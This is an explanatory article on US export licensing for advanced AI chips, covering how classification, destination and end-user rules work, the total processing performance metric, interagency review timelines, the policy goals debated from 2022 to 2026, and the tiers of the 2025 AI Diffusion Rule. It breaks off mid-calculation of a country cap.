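# Export licences for AI chips: exemptions for named companies and how they change the controls

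## How an export licence for an AI chip works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign recipient for a stated use. The United States requires one for many shipments of advanced AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military value. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations and issues the licences.

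BIS first controlled exports of AI chips in October 2022, to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and has rewritten the controls several times since. In July 2026 it exempted named recipients in the United Arab Emirates from the licence requirement. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) extended the controls in November 2026 to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The November text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the term, but both terms refer to the same chips.

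### Why a government can control chips at all

Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI. Only a handful of companies design the leading processors, Nvidia above all, and they depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so a regulator has few sellers to watch. Chips also have to be physically shipped, whereas a trained model can cross a border as a file. Large AI systems need many chips, and a data centre's worth is far harder to smuggle than a few. According to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, OpenAI trains and improves ChatGPT on tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip at issue here. Renting is the weak point, because it lets a Chinese company use chips that never enter China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel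 called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

### The questions an exporter must answer

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that explains how to use the rest, bases an exporter's duties on four facts about the transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS adds a fifth question, about what else the recipient does, to catch people who finance or ship goods for a weapons project. An export has to pass on all five, so a shipment to a forbidden recipient fails even if the destination is harmless.

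The exporter classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List and is responsible for any mistake. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics. Entry 4A090, under computers, covers servers and other equipment containing such chips. Some products reach the same performance thresholds but belong in another entry because of a different feature, often encryption, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks these with the suffix ".z". An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS, which has 14 days to reply.

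The EAR sorts destination countries into Country Groups by degree of trust. Group A:5 holds close partners such as Japan and Germany. The D groups cover specific concerns, including national security (D:1) and missile technology (D:4), and D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count of 22 countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A country can be in several groups at once.

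Advanced AI chips need a licence for Macau and for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some countries that also hold a trusted status. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 40 countries before November 2026. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted to a place, company or use that their authorisation did not cover. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless BIS has approved the recipient by name.

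An exporter may need a licence because of who will receive the chip, even if the destination alone would not require one. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement applies to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Tokyo therefore needs a licence for chips that a Japanese company there can buy without one. Exporters must also check their customers against the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties whose purchases it restricts or bars.

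The rules on how a chip will be used cover forbidden uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, and, since November 2026, some ordinary commercial computing. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

### Measuring a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number by which the EAR sort chips into weaker and stronger. The control list defines it as:

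TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts for more than one on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

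Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, usually given as about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip performs roughly twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is about the same. Khaleej Times quoted Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, as equating 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

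The later H200 also has a TPP of about 15,800, because Nvidia kept the same processor and gave it more and faster memory. TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so it does not reflect better memory, which can make a chip run a large model considerably faster.

BIS (2023) divided entry 3A090 into two main paragraphs when it revised the original controls. Paragraph .a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could split one powerful design into several small chips and sell them together. Paragraph .b covers a band of less powerful chips below those limits. A chip in neither paragraph may still need a licence for other reasons,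 but it falls outside the rules for advanced AI chips.

TPP adds up across chips, so the same measure can limit a data centre as well as a single processor. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s.

### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its processors in the United States and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip can travel from factory to customer without entering the United States. A foreign-made item can still be "subject to the EAR", and so covered by the regulations, in two ways. It may contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software. Or, under the foreign direct product rule, it may be the direct product of American technology, which means it was made with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.

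Chipmaking depends on American design software and machinery at so many steps that it is hard to find a leading-edge chip made without either. The version of the rule for advanced AI chips applies whatever country the chip is bound for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development BIS's decision in November 2026 to keep this worldwide reach while discarding most of the January 2025 rule that had introduced it. Once a Taiwanese-made chip is subject to the EAR, the exporter still goes through the same questions about item, destination, recipient and use, and sales to many buyers need no licence.

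A contract manufacturer makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what a design is for or who is behind the customer that ordered it. BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers and the companies that package finished chips to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. They can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer counts as "authorised", or by certain other routes, which BIS narrowed in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approved status.

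### Five possible answers

Once the exporter has worked through the questions, the shipment falls into one of five categories. In the last three, the exporter must apply for a licence. These three differ in their review policy, which is how favourably BIS says it will consider the application.

| Position | What the exporter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No licence required | Ships without asking BIS | H100s for a Japanese company in Japan |
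| Licence exception | Ships without a licence, after meeting set conditions | Some less powerful chips for China, after advance notice to BIS |
| Licence, presumption of approval | Applies, and can expect a yes unless reviewers find a reason against | BIS's 2023 policy for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau |
| Licence, case-by-case review | Applies, with no stated leaning either way | Chips for a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies |
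| Licence, presumption of denial | Applies, and can expect a no unless it makes an unusual case | BIS's 2023 policy for China and the rest of D:5 |

A presumption is where reviewers start, and they can depart from it in either direction. BIS can also change the presumption without changing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those chips still needed a licence, but the chances of getting one had changed.

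In both of the top two rows, the goods leave without a licence, but the rows differ in law. A licence exception applies where a licence is required, and it lifts that requirement on certain conditions. If the conditions include advance notice and the exporter forgets to give it, the exporter has shipped without a required licence and has broken the law. An export with no licence requirement has no such condition to breach. Regulators who move from an exception to licence-free status therefore lose a convenient place to impose duties of notice, record-keeping and reporting. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that the list for the Emirates grants the two separately, so a recipient can be free of the licence requirement for AI chips without being eligible for the broad exception known as Strategic Trade Authorization.

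BIS has sometimes attached conditions to licence-free status. In the five countries it added in November 2026, it lifted the licence requirement for companies with American headquarters "provided certain reporting requirements are met". With or without such a condition, exporters must still comply with the EAR's prohibitions on conduct. For example, a company that knows its customer is building a missile cannot rely on the absence of a licence requirement for the destination.

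### Who decides, and how fast

Congress has told the President to rely on several departments, including Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, to run export controls (U.S. Code, *Administration of export controls*). In ordinary licence review, BIS receives the application and issues or refuses the licence, and Defense, State and Energy may review any application they choose. According to BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, Defense and State are concerned with regional stability, the heading under which the EAR control advanced AI chips, while Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation.

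An agency that opposes a licence must give reasons and cite the law behind them. One that fails to send a recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case goes through successively higher committees, each with a deadline. The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the government's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President.

| Stage | Who acts | Latest day, counted from registration |
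|---|---|---|
| First check; decision or referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting agency | 90 |

An applicant may wait much longer than that, because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information, while officials check that the buyer is who it claims to be, and while diplomats seek assurances from a foreign government. It also stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, as one facing refusal has good reason to do.

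The rules can come from bodies that do not regularly take part in the licence review described above. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS attributed the November 2026 rule to two such bodies, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### An order of 10,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company orders 10,000 H200s, built into servers, from an American supplier. The chips fall under 3A090.a and the servers under 4A090. The order totals about 158 million TPP. Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November 2026, so the supplier needs a licence. If the buyer were the local arm of an American cloud company, the supplier could ship without a licence and report the sale. The supplier would need a licence to sell to the local arm of a Chinese company, and would lose the presumption of approval.

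Before applying, the supplier has to learn who will rent the chips. The 12 million threshold is under 8 percent of this order, so one Chinese customer of moderate size could trigger the data-centre control as well. The supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Katten notes that BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not hand over information about its customers.

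The supplier files electronically, describing the chips, the parties and the intended use. BIS registers the application, checks the classification and refers the case to the other departments by day 9. In this example, BIS reviews it under the 2023 policy for countries outside D:5, which presumes approval. Officials still want to verify the buyer, and the time this takes doesn't count towards the processing deadline. If the Malaysian government or the buyer prevented the check, BIS would take that into account in its decision. Defense then recommends approval on condition that the cloud company rents nothing to Chinese-headquartered customers, State agrees, and Energy doesn't respond within its 30 days. The supplier accepts the condition and BIS issues the licence.

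If BIS had intended to refuse the licence, it would have sent the supplier a letter of intent to deny, stating the legal basis and any changes that might save the application. The supplier would have had 20 days to respond and, once the denial became final, 45 days to appeal.

The licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the supplier must tell the buyer its conditions. If anyone lied in the application, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. BIS can also revoke a licence without notice even if the application was truthful. The chips then travel from Taiwan to wherever the supplier builds its servers, and on to Malaysia.

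The servers remain subject to the regulations after delivery. If the cloud company sells some of them to another Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer under the EAR, and sending them to another country is a reexport. Either may need BIS's permission. Under the November 2026 rule, a data-centre operator must also obtain its own licence if it begins renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after delivery, even if the servers stay where they are.

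## Deciding what the controls are for

The officials who reviewed the Malaysian cloud company's order for 10,000 H200s applied a policy that others had written. Whoever writes such a policy first has to decide what the controls should achieve. American officials, companies and researchers have proposed at least five purposes, which lead to different decisions on the same order. Suppose, for example, that the Malaysian company plans to rent a third of its chips to a Chinese app developer and the rest to customers in Southeast Asia.

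### Denying a rival military and frontier AI

Besides slowing China's military, officials wanted the first controls to keep China from building "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts cutting off China's access to the future of AI first among the reasons for the October 2022 controls. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), the historian Chris Miller traces the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". Many experts believed at the time that developers could keep improving models just by adding data and computing power, so a country without chips would fall behind.

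People who favour denial disagree about how much to deny. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, accepts a ban on sales to China's military in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Advocates of a wider ban reply that military and civilian buyers are hard to separate. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, writes in *2028* (2026) that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale, but give them no means of doing so. A government that wants denial therefore tends to refuse sales to every Chinese-headquartered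 company and to restrict remote access and chipmaking equipment.

If the purpose is denial, the controls fail once a Chinese laboratory trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, even if an American laboratory has a better one. *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Taken literally, that comparison implies that enforcement must be nearly perfect, because one large shipment of smuggled chips might be enough to train a dangerous model.

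*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this point against the controls. Defenders of the controls often say they deny China an AI "ecosystem", the economy-wide benefits of using AI everywhere, which takes far more chips than one model does. The paper finds that reasoning sensible but concludes that controls are unlikely to stop an adversary that wants frontier AI as a weapon. Some dangerous systems may need few chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took about a hundredth of the computation used for models like GPT-4.

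### Keeping a lead in computing power

A government can also accept that China will have advanced AI and try to keep a lead. Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so that China would not match a major American advance made that year until 2029 or 2030. It argues that democracies could use the time to set rules for the technology and repair weaknesses in their networks. It also expects that laboratories with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to skip safety tests, and that Beijing would negotiate more seriously with a stronger United States.

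Computing power is the AI input that Washington can most easily influence. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, similarly argued in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy but fewer and weaker chips.

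Controls meant to preserve a lead can allow some sales, because a lead is relative. When BIS began case-by-case review of some chip exports to China in January 2026, it wrote that its conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". One condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number that the seller ships to customers in the United States.

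Such a cap can protect the absolute gap in computing power while letting the ratio fall. Suppose American companies own 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies own 10. The Americans buy another 100 and the Chinese buy the 50 that the cap allows. The gap grows from 90 units to 140, but the ratio falls from 10:1 to about 3.3:1.

The ratio matters more for training frontier models, because developers need to multiply their computing power to make each further advance. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training computation doubles every six months. If a factor of two gives a six-month lead, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of about 4:1 and a 24-month lead about 16:1. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times China's computing power if it tightened its controls, which converts to a lead of about 21 months. If both countries bought chips only under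 the 50 percent cap, the ratio would move towards 2:1, or six months. The real ratio would be higher, since American companies can also buy newer chips that BIS keeps out of China. The conversion is also crude because it ignores differences in algorithms and in the share of its chips that each country uses for a single model.

The value of a lead in AI depends on how fast AI improves. Brookings reports that for Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, the central question is whether progress will accelerate towards "superintelligence", AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks, or level off for a long period. If it accelerates, a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. Brookings accepted that framing in February 2026 but judged that progress had levelled off, and that strict controls would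 therefore mainly cost American suppliers their largest foreign market. Its judgment about progress soon looked outdated. That April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and it says the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

### Keeping other countries on American hardware

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips and the cloud services, models and applications that run on them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) describes the order as a shift from restricting exports to dominating the global market. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote, "Winning the AI race = market share." AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the line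 to criticise the policy.

The best argument for this purpose is that other countries will build data centres whether or not Washington approves. If they cannot easily buy American chips, they may buy Huawei's, and Chinese companies would then supply the infrastructure for much of the world's AI. Anthropic shares this worry and supports exports of American AI because of it. It describes a possible 2028 in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, adequate models across poorer markets and give Beijing influence there. AEI's *Beijing wants to lock down AI. Washington should open it up* likewise argues that officials should distinguish denying rivals advanced capabilities from restricting everyone else's access.

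The administration kept denial as a goal when it began promoting exports. Feith summarises the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as a policy of denying advanced computing power to adversaries and pressing allies to adopt matching controls. The two goals are compatible when exports go to partners, but they conflict over sales to China, which increase both American market share and Chinese computing power.

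Whether the policy succeeds depends on which market officials measure. AI Frontiers argues that the White House is trying to use hardware sales to win loyalty to American software, a strategy borrowed from 5G phone networks and based on a misunderstanding of AI. A data centre full of American chips can still run a Chinese model. Feith would count cloud services, models and applications as well as chips, and warns that Chinese firms with American chips could build AI platforms and sell them to third countries. If hardware does create loyalty, countries that buy more American chips should also use more American cloud services and models than similar countries that buy fewer.

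In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejects the commercial approach. He compares AI's importance with that of nuclear weapons and proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to accept common standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. A regulator with this aim would consider how a buyer governs, whereas one who judged success by market share could approve almost any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries.

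### Using access as a bargaining chip

Controls can also give a government something to trade. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes a "transactional turn" under President Trump, in which the government lets China buy some chips on conditions and collects a 25 percent tariff on each shipment. RealClearMarkets' *Export controls risk forfeiting the AI race* (2026) gives the strategic argument for limited sales, which is that the United States keeps some influence over Chinese companies while they depend on American technology and would lose it in a complete separation. The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire* reports critics' response that American companies may end up financing the AI that replaces them.

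Using controls as a bargaining tool means keeping ones that officials can tighten or relax quickly, and relaxing them only in return for something. The policy succeeds if the concession is worth more than the chips. This is hard to combine with denial, because a control meant to deny a dangerous capability no longer serves its purpose once a government trades it away. The other side can bargain as well. Feith recounts that in 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed party, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

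Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the value of the offer of American chips, because controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, each improvement in China's own chips should reduce what Beijing will concede for American ones.

Governments can also offer access to chips in return for safety commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, under which countries would receive advanced chips in return for verifiable assurances. China could join on the same terms. The best chips are hard to stockpile, so members would have a continuing reason to comply. The paper concedes that large importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent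 limits on their access.

### Seeing who trains large models

Governments learn from licence applications who is buying chips and why. Some researchers think this information could matter as much as the power to refuse a licence. In the central academic paper on governing AI through chips, Sastry and colleagues argue that control over computing power lets governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. Export controls mostly use the second of these abilities. The paper's 19 authors differ widely on which policies are desirable and take no single position.

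One of its proposals is an international chip registry. Manufacturers would give each AI chip a unique identifier, and sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors could then compare the ledger with the chips in a data centre and hold someone responsible for any that had gone missing. Cloud companies could report large customers, since they already bill by the hour for each chip. They might be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading a customer's data, because a data centre that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model usually keeps its data on site.

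One argument for sharing such information with rivals comes from the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own. Governments that cannot see each other's AI projects might make the same mistake.

A regulator that wants to track AI chips should often prefer a sale with reporting duties to a refusal, because chips that a customer smuggles or buys from Huawei appear in no American record. One measure of success is the number of AI chips that governments could not quickly locate and bring under monitoring, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises as a research question.

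Sastry and colleagues warn that reporting would create a register of who is training what, which would attract spies and could expose trade secrets. Regulators can also learn little about a buyer's purposes from its identity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls export controls a blunt instrument that blocks legitimate uses too, and notes that BIS asked in 2023 for technical ways to stop buyers from combining many chips to train dangerous models. Experts disagree about whether these methods can work.

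### Five decisions on one order

The Malaysian order would fare differently under each purpose.

| Purpose | Likely decision | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military and frontier AI | Refuse, unless the buyer drops its Chinese customer | Proof that the customer cannot train dangerous models on the chips |
| Keep a lead in computing power | Approve, if American buyers do not have to wait | Many similar orders that together narrow the ratio |
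| Keep other countries on American hardware | Approve quickly | Evidence that the data centre will mainly promote Chinese AI services |
| Bargain | Approve in return for something, such as Malaysian action against smuggling | Malaysia's refusal |
| See who trains models | Approve, with reports on customers and large training runs | The buyer's refusal to report |

Real rules mix these purposes. In January 2026 BIS required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, which helps protect the US lead. It also required them to list remote users from China and several other countries, which helps BIS see who is using the chips, and to certify that the sale complied with the controls on military users, which helps keep chips from those users. Such a rule can achieve one purpose and fail at another, so regulators need to decide in advance which takes priority.

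### The case against controls

Chipmakers have been among the sharpest critics of the controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Nvidia and Microsoft with Anthropic, which supports stronger controls. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic backed the worldwide licensing system of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia loses customers when Washington refuses sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and needs the same scarce chips.

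The most common objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* sets out this argument before rejecting it. Sastry and colleagues take it seriously because denying China chips strengthens its incentive to create a supply chain without American involvement, and if China succeeds, the United States loses its ability to govern AI through chips. Other buyers may react similarly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research warning of "design-out", in which companies remove American parts from their products so that American rules no longer apply.

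Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main chip subsidies years before 2022. On this view, China will try to replace American chips whatever Washington does, and selling China more of them would only help its AI companies in the meantime.

Both sides expect Chinese spending on chips to rise, so a rise cannot settle the dispute. If the critics are right, Chinese output should gain on Nvidia's faster than it did before the controls, and Chinese chipmakers should lose customers and momentum when Washington loosens the controls. If the defenders are right, the gap should widen. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

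A related objection is that Chinese engineers learn to do more with fewer chips when chips are scarce. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, seemed to prove this in January 2025 with a model close to the best American ones. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that such results made controls more important. Anthropic later argued that better algorithms multiply the value of chips and that researchers need many chips to discover them. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year, while the computation needed for the best model of the day keeps rising. To support the objection, Chinese laboratories with far fewer chips would therefore have to match the best American models of the same date, not last year's, without copying them.

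Critics also argue that lost sales deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research, and hand that revenue to Chinese competitors. The loss is real only if the chips would otherwise go unsold. When factories cannot make enough for everyone, refusing a Chinese order frees chips for another customer, and BIS's demand that China sales not delay American orders suggests that officials saw a risk of shortage. If the critics are right, chip designers with large Chinese sales will cut research spending compared with designers that sold little there. Their opponents expect other buyers to make up the difference. That is more plausible during a boom than after one, so evidence from a period of shortage would not show that controls always cost American companies little.

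The remaining objection is that controls can antagonise other governments and shift business to allied companies. Foreign governments protested against the January 2025 licensing system, as Morrison Foerster notes, and according to the Asia Society essay, critics say American controls provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Feith, who supports controls, says that Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment undercut American ones in China.

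His answer is closer coordination, and his example is the Dutch government's cooperation since 2019 in keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Amodei's coalition would also reward its members by letting them get chips freely. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, American officials took this approach on the assumption that partners would resist at first and then align. If they were right, partner governments should adopt matching controls and their companies' sales to China should fall. Otherwise, those companies should gain the Chinese customers that American companies lose.

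## Licensing by country, by company or by data centre, 2022 to 2026

A government can require a licence because of where a chip is going, who is buying it or which building it will run in. An exporter can tell the country from the delivery address, but has to research a buyer's owners to learn where its parent company is based, and has to rely on a data centre's operator to learn who rents its chips. Between October 2022 and November 2026 the United States used all three criteria, often adding one because buyers had found a way round another.

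### China in 2022, some 40 countries in 2023

The October 2022 controls applied mainly by country. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and to certain companies on the Entity List. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that officials allowed no quota of licence-free chips because they believed Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even a small number. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, BIS also reserved the right to tighten restrictions on a company if its government stopped American officials from checking how the company used the goods.

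A rule based on destination is easy to apply, but both sellers and buyers found ways around this one. Chip designers, including Nvidia, made products that fell just below the performance limits, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The 2022 limits had relied partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS replaced this test with performance density. Chinese companies also obtained or used restricted items through third countries, and BIS gave this as its reason for widening the country list, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

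In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement beyond China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, 43 countries by Mondaq's count, including Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The wider list let BIS examine orders in places where it suspected transshipment, but the list left out Singapore and Malaysia, where many data centres were built over the next three years.

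BIS added the headquarters rule at the same time, so from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The rule covered a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, but only worked if the seller recognised the buyer as Chinese. Sales to other buyers in Singapore needed no licence, so a sale to a disguised subsidiary produced no application for officials to check. In January 2025 BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips.

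Lawyers still dispute whether the headquarters rule covered rented chips. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that guidance widely cited. In November 2026 BIS took a broader view of the rule, which covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that this wording always included a data centre where a Chinese company was the purchaser, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the computing power remotely. BIS thinks companies that read the rule more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable".

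### Approving individual data centres in 2024

The 2023 country list delayed large orders by data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere that had no connection with China, because each one needed a licence. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered them an alternative, based on an older programme under which a vetted foreign site can receive listed goods without individual licences.

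A data centre applied once, and if BIS approved it, suppliers could ship to it without separate licences as long as the goods, name and address matched its entry in the regulations. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) notes that sites in China and other D:5 countries could not apply. During the review, BIS could ask an operator for details of its customers, security and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The host government also had to give assurances about the technology. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presented high standards of physical and cyber security as the programme's main protection.

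This was the first design to deal with what happens inside the data centre. Checking the customer list can catch a Chinese tenant that checking the owner would miss. But the programme was voluntary, and an operator had a reason to join only if its suppliers otherwise needed licences. A data centre in Malaysia could already buy as many chips as it could pay for, so it gained nothing by opening its records to BIS.

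The programme also had to decide which company to treat as the data centre, because different companies may own the chips, own the building, provide security and run the computers. In January 2025 BIS clarified that the owner of the chips should apply and that a separate operator needed its own authorisation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's earlier rules had aimed to keep chips from particular countries and companies. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, also covered sales to friendly buyers and limited how much computing power they could gather in one place. BIS reasoned that AI developers would soon train their best models on clusters many times larger than any then in use, and that even a cluster owned by a vetted company in an allied country carried some risk of theft or diversion. It also accepted that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American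 ones would not, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad.

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the more powerful class of chips to any country, but exempted or approved most buyers on conditions. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the requirement was made worldwide because earlier rules did not control exports to many destinations, which left room for diversion. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

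#### Three tiers of country

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located and headquartered in the tier could buy unlimited chips under a licence exception. It first had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or for forbidden uses, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS received the certificate only after a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

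BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. All other countries fell into the middle tier, including Brazil, India, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The top tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland and Portugal, for example, were in the middle tier.

#### What the country cap allowed

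For the middle tier BIS presumed approval of licences until a country reached its cap, after which it would refuse them. The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. With the H100 at 15,840 TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s

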